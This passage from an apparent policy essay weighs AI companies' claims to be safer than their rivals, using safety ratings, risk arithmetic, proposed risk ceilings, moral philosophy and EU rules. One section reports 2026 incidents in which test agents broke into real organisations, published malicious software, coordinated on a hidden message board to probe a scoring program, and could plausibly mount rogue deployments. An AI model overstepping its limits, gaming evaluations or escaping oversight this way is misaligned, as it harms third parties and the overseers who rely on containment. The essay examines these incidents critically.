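The same arithmetic applies to a joint pause, which one company can spoil. If four companies each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the pause does harm, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one will break it.

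Real companies' errors aren't independent, because the companies hire from one another and read the same research. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 20 percent however many companies there were. But then four companies agreeing that a model was safe would be no better evidence than one company's opinion.

### What outside ratings can separate

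Two nonprofits have tried to compare the companies from outside. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts assessed nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded the companies in the areas they covered and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

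In a narrower assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's researchers scored twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table gives the results for five companies, alongside their scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous July.

| Company | Index, July 2025 | Index, July 2026 | SaferAI's framework score |
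|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 0.65 (F) | 16% |

Anthropic comes first in every column, so it has the best outside support of all the companies that claim to be the safest, but that support is weaker than the ranking suggests. SaferAI scored criteria in steps, and moving from "partially addressed" to "moderately addressed" adds 25 points on that criterion. If all 65 criteria counted equally, OpenAI's framework could erase Anthropic's one-point lead by moving up that step on three of them. The researchers also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

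The institute's experts considered the new policy and still rated Anthropic's framework the best, at B−, but one of them thought the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

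The leading company also often changes from one measure to another, which the overall scores don't show. In SaferAI's assessment, Anthropic led on governance and on measures to reduce risk, while OpenAI led on identifying and analysing risks. Meta scored highest for describing how a catastrophe might come about, with xAI second. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four kinds of danger that SaferAI suggested. Each of these companies can truthfully say that it does something better than most or all of the others, and motivated judgement will lead it to treat that as the thing that matters.

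Both ratings depend on what companies choose to write down. The institute can't verify their claims, and it left out the protection of model weights because companies disclose so little about it. SaferAI warns that a company may do more or less than its framework says. It cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had committed it to sharing its evaluation results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly tells business customers that the index doesn't certify how safely any model performs in use.

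Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index didn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open-weight models, and some safeguards the experts looked for make less sense for those. But a company that releases such models can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral had promised to do at the Seoul summit in 2024 and, by SaferAI's count, hadn't done. Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek also didn't answer the institute's survey, which partly explains their low grades.

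Raters also disagree about companies higher in the rankings. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, an independent project that also scores companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI attributes the difference to its own focus on explicit commitments, where Google DeepMind's wording is often vague. It also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ranking.

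A good rank is weak evidence of how dangerous a company is. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans. The institute's report describes a "safety-washing" critique, which holds that companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

### The break-ins of 2026

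The experts' evidence only went up to 3 June 2026. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, which seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

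At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that two of its Claude models and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One of them, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

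These two companies ranked highest in both ratings, so their incidents seriously weaken any claim that the leading companies have the problem under control. But the incidents are weak evidence about which company is safer. OpenAI's involved far more agents, and Anthropic's affected more organisations. Outsiders don't know how many tests each company ran, and a company that ran ten times as many could have more break-ins even if it was more careful in each test.

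Differences in what companies detect and report distort the comparison further. Suppose one company's agents break out four times in a year, and it notices and reports all four. Another company's agents break out ten times, and it notices and reports only two. The second company looks twice as safe, although its agents broke out two and a half times as often. A lack of reported incidents at Meta or xAI could therefore mean better containment, fewer risky tests or less monitoring.

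METR's findings from earlier in the year suggest that the danger wasn't limited to one company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also gave it non-public information. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Its summary reports this finding for the companies together, so it doesn't support any one company's claim to be safer than the others.

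The companies' responses are somewhat more informative, because stopping work costs money. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But both companies reacted after the harm, and in similar ways.

### Safer without being the safest

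A defender of these companies can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a company does good if it is safer than whatever it displaces, even if it isn't the safest.

In the earlier example of a race, the first company to arrive decides the outcome for everyone. If two evenly matched companies have risks of 1 and 5 percent, the average risk is 3 percent. A third company with a risk of 2 percent and an equal chance of winning lowers the average to about 2.7 percent, although it isn't the safest. If it drives the riskiest company out of the race, the average falls to 1.5 percent.

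This reply refutes the idea that three of the four companies must be wrong to exist, but the newcomer's effect still depends on which company it displaces. A company that advertises its care will attract staff and investors who value care, and many of them would otherwise have gone to its most careful rival. If the newcomer in the example takes the place of the company with a 1 percent risk, the average rises to 3.5 percent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which the ratings place second, not from a company that failed the index. All of this also assumes that the rivals don't speed up in response.

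The defender's second point is that refusing to compare companies would help the worst of them. If customers, recruits and officials treated every claim to be safer as worthless, a careful company would gain no advantage over a careless one. The Future of Life Institute hopes its index will create "reputational pressure" against commercial incentives to neglect safety. SaferAI adds that when one company makes a commitment, its rivals find it harder to call that commitment impractical.

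SaferAI also calculated that a company adopting the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54 percent. The best actual framework scored 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Under this comparison, even the leading company has something to improve, whereas a company that compares itself with its least careful rival can stop improving once it is slightly better.

Outside evaluators could make such comparisons much more useful. Four competing companies have already let METR examine their internal models. If METR ran the same tests at each and published the results by company, the company with the best results could support its claim to be safer with evidence its rivals couldn't produce.

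## Whether the reasoning can excuse any level of risk

A developer could prove that it is the safest of all and still pose far too much risk. The same problem arises when a developer proves that its new model adds little to the risk its rivals already create. A limit on the risk each model may add does not limit the total risk, which can keep growing as more models are built.

### Twelve releases and eight developers

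Suppose every developer follows a rule that a new model may be up to 10 percent riskier than the most dangerous model on sale, and that model now creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The next model may raise the chance to 1.1 percent, and the one after it to 1.21 percent. After twelve releases at the limit, the chance is about 3.1 percent, and after twenty-four it is nearly 10 percent. Four developers that each released three models a year would make the first twelve releases in a year without breaking the rule.

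A limit stated in percentage points slows the increase in risk but doesn't stop it. If each release could add 0.1 points, a 1 percent chance would rise to 2.2 percent after twelve releases and 10 percent after ninety.

Total risk can also be high when every developer's own risk is low. If eight developers each create an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7 percent. Each developer adds only 0.93 percentage points to the risk from the other seven, so a rule that let each add up to 1 point would let all eight go ahead. If these are yearly chances and nothing changes, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 55 percent.

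The rule even becomes easier to satisfy as the world becomes more dangerous. If a developer's own risk is *e* and its rivals together create an independent risk *R*, the developer adds

*e*(1 − *R*),

because its catastrophe makes a difference only if its rivals don't cause one anyway. A developer with a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe adds 50 points if its rivals are harmless, but only 5 points if they already create a 90 percent chance. If the risks overlap completely, it adds nothing once a single rival is as dangerous as it is. So marginal risk alone sets no ceiling.

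### Sudden collapse and slow drift

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparison with rivals could erode safety standards, even if every company assessed its marginal risk perfectly. One is a "race to the bottom", in which a single company abandons its safeguards and becomes the baseline for the others, which quickly lower their own to stay competitive. Williams and colleagues think this is possible, given the intense competition, unless a government steps in.

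The other is a "boiling frog" effect, in which many companies each make a small reduction in safety that looks reasonable by itself. Total risk rises without anyone noticing, especially if no regulator or other body tracks it. Something similar can happen when regulators clear each new medical device by comparing it with an earlier one.

In a collapse, a government can identify the company that started it and make that company restore its safeguards, which would remove the other companies' excuse. No single company starts a drift, so a government could stop it only by estimating total risk. Williams and colleagues also expect the public to react more slowly to a gradual change, though researchers or journalists might notice the trend, particularly after an accident.

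The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, warns of "risk creep", in which several models could together increase risk a great deal although none crossed a threshold by itself. It also says that irresponsible developers could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing risky models. This warning is hard to dismiss as hostile, because the Forum's members are the six companies whose policies compare their models with rivals'. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that these comparisons may give companies a false sense of safety while absolute risk rises.

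These are arguments about incentives, and nobody has measured total risk well enough to show that it has crept up in this way. Companies' policies provide suggestive evidence at most. Williams and Freund worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use its February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute found weaker pause commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which is consistent with that worry but doesn't show that those companies were following Anthropic. Weaker commitments also don't necessarily mean weaker safeguards, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

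### Krueger's objections and the replies

In his post *marginal risk is bs*, the AI researcher David Krueger compares a developer with a careless biology laboratory. He thinks it is obvious that a second laboratory's carelessness doesn't excuse the first laboratory, and that people generally don't accept such an excuse for conduct that could kill.

The analogy fits accidents and loss of control best, because a second careless laboratory adds nearly all of its own risk to the risk from the first. It fits misuse less well. If the other laboratory had already published instructions for making the virus, publishing them again might add very little risk, which is closer to what the safeguard argument claims.

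Krueger thinks developers should agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks. He thinks treating marginal risk as a normal standard works against such an agreement and leaves everyone with the unacceptable risk.

Krueger also makes practical objections. He expects each developer's marginal risk to be at least a tenth of the total, and dividing a chance of human extinction by ten would hardly make it acceptable. A developer can also get around a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same speed. A model that adds 3 percentage points to a misuser's chance of success would exceed a half-point limit, but six successive models that add half a point each would not. Krueger suggests that a limit on the *rate* of increase would make more sense for a developer working alone, though he had not seen anyone propose one.

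His last practical objection is that the increases compound across companies. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1 percent in a month, the total risk rises by about 10 percent. After a year at that rate, it would more than triple.

The reader who disputed the claim about a tenth gave each developer an 80 percent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10 percent chance of having made it safe by then. The first such AI decides the outcome. The reader compared two developers with three, but the same assumptions also give a figure for one developer.

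| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Krueger accepted that his analysis was too naive and said it was more accurate when risks are small. He added that it fails when developers' risks are correlated, as they are when companies use similar technology.

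The correction shows that his arithmetic was wrong, but it strengthens his conclusion. Under a rule that let each developer add up to 3 percentage points of risk, the third developer could go ahead in a world with an 89 percent chance of catastrophe. The reader agreed that such calculations overlook the possibility of coordination, and that having more developers makes it more likely that one will break an agreement.

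### What could set a ceiling

Critics, companies and researchers have proposed or tried several limits. The table applies them to the two earlier examples, using invented numbers where a limit needs one.

| Limit | Twelve releases, each 10% riskier | Eight developers at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-date baseline, at most 1 point above the starting level | Stops the eighth release | Stops none |
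| Absolute ceiling of 2.5% for each developer | Stops the tenth | Stops none |
| Safeguards stricter than the rival's | Stops none, if each model has slightly better filters | Stops none |
| Shared cap of 2.5% on total risk | Stops the tenth | Stops the third developer, or cuts each to about 0.3% |
| Disclosure and a call for regulation | Stops none | Stops none |
| Outside approval | Depends on the approver's standard | Depends on the approver's standard |

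A fixed-date baseline stops drift, because a developer can't get a new allowance for added risk by taking smaller steps. Risk can still build up across companies if each compares only its own model with the baseline. A company could also evade the baseline by changing its date. Moving it from 2023 to 2026 would count all the risk that AI added in between as background. Or the company could use the fixed date only to decide whether a model is dangerous, and compare itself with rivals when it chooses safeguards, as Anthropic did in 2025.

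The Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers could keep to a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international standards. It mentions an alternative in which developers promise safeguards as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information to make that possible. This promise would prevent a collapse if the baseline meant the industry's average, but not if it meant the company with the weakest safeguards. It would not prevent drift, because the same safeguards leave more risk when the model is more capable. For example, a filter that misses 5 in every 100 dangerous requests does more harm when the model gives better answers to the requests it misses.

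An absolute ceiling forbids risk above a set level, whatever rivals do. Other industries express such ceilings as numbers. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, failures in American aviation that would prevent a safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable.

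AI companies have preferred to state their risk limits in words rather than numbers. Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) to keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises companies for using terms such as "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company can meet such a limit by changing what it considers acceptable.

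A company can also avoid a risk ceiling by not concluding that it has reached it. Williams and Freund report that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite. Reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A ceiling for each model also doesn't limit total risk, because a company could stay under it and release more models. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI by a risk budget, defines risk as the expected harm over a set period, so a limit on it would count all releases together. But the budget would require probability estimates that nobody can yet make well.

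A rule to stay stricter than the rival, such as the one in OpenAI's competitor clause, limits a company's risk only relative to other companies' risk. If the worst company's risk rose to 30 percent, another could go to 29. Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard at similar cost could instead raise standards. Williams and Freund think it supports a "race to the top" and want other companies to adopt it. But the cost condition excuses a company from matching the most expensive protections, such as security against state-backed thieves.

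A shared cap is the only limit in the table that restrains the eight developers by itself. But it would cause disputes over how to divide the allowance. If a ninth developer arrived, the other eight would have to cut their risk or keep the newcomer out, and they might be glad of a reason to keep it out. Developers in countries that hadn't joined could ignore the cap.

Even a shared limit can loosen if it is measured against the latest systems. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a scheme modelled on bank regulation, in which a coordinator scores each model and sets the safety measures it needs. The score multiplies the computing power used in training by the model's autonomy and by its reach, meaning the share of users and systems it could affect. The scheme measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as that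 one, an older model's score would halve, although the model was just as dangerous as before. The computing-power term doesn't shift this way, so larger models would still score higher. But a regulator who wanted a firm ceiling would have to fix the autonomy scale too.

A duty to disclose risk does not limit how much risk a company can take. The most detailed version is Anthropic's, which applies when the company relies on marginal risk. Williams and Freund doubt that a report that admits an unacceptable risk but defends the release would cause the same reaction as a pause. They also think Anthropic's advocacy for regulation has lagged behind what its own reasoning calls for. A company could meet the duty by lobbying for a weak law, or avoid it by calling the risk low.

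A developer no longer judges its own case if it needs approval from someone independent. Anthropic needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but this approval is less independent because the board runs the company. The outside reviewers it plans to use for some reports must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release. Aviation regulators have more power. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than leaving it to airlines or manufacturers.

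Anthropic thinks the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, since a company could otherwise look for the country with the most lenient standards. An independent approver would still need a ceiling on risk, because one who asked only whether each model added more than 10 percent would approve all twelve releases.

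### A ceiling at one company

Defenders of the comparison with rivals can accept that it sets no limit on risk and still deny that a company should adopt a limit on its own. Anthropic argues that total risk is what matters to society, and that one company's limit may not lower it.

If one of the eight developers stopped because it couldn't meet its own ceiling, total risk would fall from 7.7 to 6.8 percent, unless the dangers overlapped completely or the other seven responded by taking more risk. So the defenders are right that one company's ceiling can fail to reduce total risk, or even increase it. This is a good reason to want a ceiling that covers every developer, but it does not show that the industry can do without one.

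A ceiling on one company's risk can also have effects that this calculation leaves out. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original aim of such policies was to create "forcing functions". If a company had declared it unsafe to train a certain model without certain protections, it would have to develop those protections urgently, and rivals could then copy them. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have prompted others to act. But they doubt that the company would ever have paused, and prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

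The participation argument also puts no limit on the risk it can excuse. In the example from the replies to Krueger, two developers create an 86.4 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose a third joins them with a 50 percent chance of making its AI safe, instead of their 10 percent, and an equal chance of being first. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 76 percent. If the other two won't change course, the third developer has made the world safer by building an AI with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone.

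At that level of danger, though, it becomes harder to believe that the rivals won't change course. Krueger said in the same discussion that few people would want to take such a risk even if they were the only ones building. He compared the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by deserting when everyone else cooperates. Companies would keep an agreement to stop as long as each trusted the others to keep it. But they would all have to believe the estimate, because a company that put its own risk at 2 percent would keep building even if another put its own at 72 percent.

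## Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

Unless developers agree to stop, each can claim that it is allowed to create a danger because others would create it anyway. Philosophers have debated this kind of claim since the 1970s, often using weapons research as their example. They usually assume that the speaker is right about the facts, and ask whether those facts would excuse the speaker's actions.

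A developer can use "someone else would do it" to claim either that its act makes no difference (the safeguard argument) or that its act makes things better (the participation and pace arguments).

### George the chemist

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a new chemistry PhD in poor health who can't find a job. His wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

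Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, so they think George should obviously take the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Bernard Williams doubted this answer. He objected that utilitarianism leaves no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. Lecture notes titled *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) call the utilitarian alternative "negative responsibility". On this view, George would be responsible for the other man's research if he could have prevented it by taking the job.

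Bernard Williams connected this question with integrity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of his work is about how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects. If George must drop his opposition to chemical weapons whenever someone keener would otherwise do the work, what he does with his life depends on other people's plans.

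Bernard Williams thought a utilitarian could not reach a more comfortable verdict by counting indirect effects, such as George's guilt or the example he might set. If taking the job is best, a utilitarian has to see the guilt as irrational and give it little weight. George is also too obscure to set an example, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already.

An AI company has a weaker excuse than George. George would fill the only vacancy and so keep the keener man out, but a new company usually keeps no one out. Its choice is also public, so it can set an example. An engineer deciding whether to join a frontier developer is in a position closer to George's if the company would otherwise hire someone less careful.

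### Glover's replies to the excuse

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses a scientist who admits that his country would do better not to research chemical weapons, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in a similar way. Glover pointed out that if this excuse works, it is hard to find a wrong act it wouldn't cover. It would even excuse a hired killer, since someone else would always take the job.

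Glover treated the excuse "my part is too small to matter" separately. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit has done anyone noticeable harm, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. A developer that adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe therefore can't treat the addition as zero. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a developer that adds no risk, just as an extra vote adds nothing once a candidate has enough to win.

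People often reply to the scientist by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thought this reply fails. A full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that someone equally qualified would otherwise do the work. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, the result would be no worse than if they refused. Following a test that ignores what others will actually do can be disastrous. For example, a country might disarm because universal disarmament would be good, and its armed neighbors might then destroy it. The pace argument about pausing alone is similar.

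Glover also rejected the objection that the scientist is unfair to others. Someone who doesn't help push a car makes the others push harder, but someone who doesn't vote for a candidate who will win anyway burdens nobody. On this point, the excuse may work less well for a developer than for the scientist, because a company that drops costly safeguards and takes customers from more careful rivals does make their restraint more expensive.

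Glover thought the better replies to this excuse concern the choice's other effects. A scientist who turns down a weapons research job could do useful research instead, while the other applicant might not look for useful work if he didn't get the job. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable. Someone who takes the job can still campaign against such work, but he will look like a hypocrite.

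Glover thought people often underestimate a kind of side effect he called a spiral. For example, when some people sell a falling currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Competitor clauses might cause a spiral of this kind, a race to the bottom.

These effects don't always defeat the excuse. Glover imagined a scientist with little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work, and accepted that he might be justified in taking the job. A leading AI company can't easily claim to lack influence, because the argument for participating depends on the company being able to change what rivals do. If its example can make them more careful, its refusal to build might too. Karnofsky would answer that a company that stops may soon lose its influence.

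Some people would refuse the job whatever the consequences. Glover named this attitude after a line in which the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn says that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through me. Glover objected that someone who follows this principle when refusing makes things worse keeps his hands clean, but other people will probably suffer for it. He thought we should accept the excuse where side effects don't defeat it, but that sometimes we shouldn't publicize that we have, because most people don't reason subtly and tend to favor their own interests. AI developers have instead written the excuse into their public policies.

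### Two men who shoot at once

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, agreed that we should measure the good or harm an act does by the difference it makes. If four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, a fifth person should go and save ten people elsewhere, even though he could claim a share in the larger rescue by joining it. But in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he thought it a mistake to consider only the effects of each act by itself.

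Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made him worse off, because he would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

He defined the group that does the harm as the smallest group that could have prevented it by all acting differently. This leaves out bystanders and also some people who act. In another of his cases, X has given a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Y does this because the man is already dying. If X hadn't poisoned him, the man would have lived, so X alone is responsible for the harm, and Y acts rightly.

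Under this definition, an AI developer's responsibility depends largely on what it would have done if its rivals had held back. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models, and each would have done so regardless of the other. They do the harm together, and neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other. If the second company released its model only because the first already had, the first alone is responsible for the harm. The second company's defence therefore depends on whether it would stop if its rivals did, which outsiders could test by offering it a joint pause.

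Suppose two companies each defend building a dangerous AI system by saying the other would have built it anyway. If each would have stopped on seeing the other stop, the defence fails for both, because either could have ended the danger by stopping first.

Parfit later rejected his own appeal to groups. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He argued that individuals make decisions and deserve blame, and that a group's decision is nothing more than the decisions of its members. Judged by all the facts, the two shooters together acted wrongly, but neither did so individually.

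Whether each shooter deserves blame is a separate question that depends on what he believed and intended. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder. If they had agreed to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to fire. If they had no agreement but each was certain the other would fire, Parfit thought we have to ask why they fired. He also denied that there is a fixed amount of blame to share out, so two murderers don't each deserve half the blame that one would.

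### Three questions behind the excuse

A developer that says others would do the same may be answering only one of three questions:

- Did the act make things worse than they would otherwise have been?
- Is the developer responsible for what it did?
- May the people it put at risk complain?

Comparing a developer with its rivals is directly relevant to whether its act made things worse, but much less relevant to whether it is responsible, as the example of the two shooters shows. Whether people have grounds to complain also depends on whether they had a say and who created the situation.

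Another of Bernard Williams's cases shows that being responsible for a harm can differ from giving the people at risk grounds for complaint. Jim, a traveler in South America, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty innocent people. The captain offers to free the others if Jim kills one of the captives. If he does, he is responsible for a death, but he has saved nineteen people, and the captives had begged him to accept.

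A careful developer that lowers the total risk also improves most people's chances. But the public hasn't begged it to build anything, and a developer that helped start the race is less like Jim than like someone who helped round up the captives. So people could accept that its latest model lowered the risk and still complain about its part in creating the danger.

### When the replacement is certain, likely or mutual

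Suppose first that replacement is certain because everyone who would misuse the developer's model already has an equally capable open-weight one. Releasing the developer's model then makes that misuse no more likely, but the developer is still responsible for helping any attacker who uses its model. Victims have a weaker complaint than if the developer could have protected them, but they may reasonably ask why it helped. A company that relaxed its filters so that biologists could do useful work has a better answer than one that did so to save money.

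More often, a rival would probably, but not certainly, create the same danger. If the chance of that is 90 percent, the developer still adds a tenth of the expected harm. For a danger with a 1 percent chance of killing a million people, the expected harm is 10,000 deaths, and the developer adds 1,000 of them. Parfit called it a mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are high, and argued that a nuclear engineer should take seriously even a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

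George might still do good by taking the job if his replacement were only likely. Let *p* be the chance that the keener man gets the job if George refuses, and *k* the harm that man would do as a multiple of the harm George would do. If the job would otherwise stay empty, George lowers the expected harm by accepting when

*pk* > 1.

If the other man would do one and a half times as much harm, *p* must be above two-thirds. For a company, *p* is the chance that its work replaces a rival's. That may be far lower than the chance that the rival goes ahead.

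Two developers may each say that stopping alone would be pointless because the other would still build. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 4 percent if at least one builds and zero if neither does. Holding back then can't increase the danger, and it removes the danger if the other developer also holds back. In his 1988 draft, Parfit concluded that someone in such a position should hold back if there is the slightest chance that enough others will.

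The pace argument assumes that stopping alone does harm. Suppose the risk is 4 percent if both build, 5 percent if only one does, and zero if neither does. Let *q* be the chance that the other developer holds back. The expected risk is then

4(1 − *q*) + 5*q* = 4 + *q* percent if the developer builds, and

5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 5*q* percent if it holds back.

Holding back is safer if *q* is above one-sixth, or about 17 percent. If a lone pause raised the risk to 8 percent, *q* would have to be above one-third. Under either assumption, a developer can't justify building just by showing that its rival will probably carry on.

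The developers can raise *q* by talking to each other. Parfit argued in 1984 that someone who has done the best he could alone may still have failed if he could have persuaded his group to do better. He also described a conditional agreement, in which each person promises to act well provided everyone else makes the same promise. Nobody then has to hold back alone, but everyone must trust the others to keep their word. Parfit thought large groups would struggle to reach unanimity, but this is less of an obstacle for a handful of frontier developers.

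### The same argument inside the AI industry

People deciding whether to work for AI companies have begun to argue in these terms. The post *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on a dispute within the AI safety movement. A deontological bar is a rule against a kind of act, even when the act would have good consequences. Alexander reports that some campaigners for an AI pause suspect there is such a bar against supporting any AI company, even the least irresponsible one. He mentions an online poll asking whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to be only 90 percent as brutal as the average guard.

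The post replies that the prohibition on helping a dangerous company applies only to people who believe the company is likely to cause great harm. Anyone else who helps has at most made a factual mistake. A commenter objected that rules coordinate people by applying regardless of what they believe. The objection matters for AI because a rule that excused sincere optimists would excuse the companies most likely to underestimate the danger. Even if the post is right, its argument does little to excuse executives who say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe.

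Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design its model's character, answers the three questions differently. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he estimates that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future. He writes that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". He thinks no developer has an adequate plan and that the benefits don't currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. He supports restraint across the industry, and thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race alone.

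Carlsmith therefore accepts the public's complaint and still takes the job. Like George, he has personal reasons as well as moral ones. He decided to accept company shares for now, partly to donate money and support a family, and acknowledged that the shares could bias his judgment. A commenter had argued that someone in his role shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if he concluded that the company must stop.

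### What a careful developer may do on each view

| View | May a careful developer take part? |
|---|---|
| Only consequences count (Glover, and Parfit in 1988) | Yes, if taking part lowers the expected harm, counting side effects and the chance that others would stop too |
| People can do wrong together (Parfit in 1984) | Yes, if it lowers the expected harm, would hold back if its rivals did, and has tried to persuade them |
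| Integrity matters (Bernard Williams) | No general answer, but someone who opposes the work may have reason to refuse even if that makes things worse |
| There is a bar on creating such dangers | No, whatever its rivals do |
| Those at risk must consent | Only with permission from the public or its representatives |

Someone who counts only consequences would say the careful developer not only may take part but ought to, if that is the best option available, just as George ought to take his job. This view sets no upper limit on the risk.

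A prohibition limits the risk a developer may impose, but its supporters have to say where the limit is. Drivers impose a small chance of death on other people, and few would call that killing. A prohibition on any risk would forbid driving, so a prohibition on building AI needs a threshold. People who disagree about how dangerous a model is will disagree about whether it crosses that threshold.

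If consent is required, the decision is no longer the developer's. A company could offer a government its safety record, and evidence that its rivals are worse, as reasons to let it build. This might be enough to earn permission, but the company would still have to ask.

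## What AI laws, codes and official bodies say about comparison with rivals

If a developer needs the public's permission to create a danger, the public's representatives could grant or refuse it through laws and official codes. Few of these texts mention rivals directly. Whether a developer may measure its risk against what rivals would build depends mostly on how a text defines risk and whom the developer has to convince.

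### The European Union's limit

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning risks that the models' abilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety or society. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes a chapter on these risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months, assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

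A company that signs the Code may proceed with a model only if the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. It must assess four risks: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It also estimates the probability and severity of harm, and allows a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risk again.

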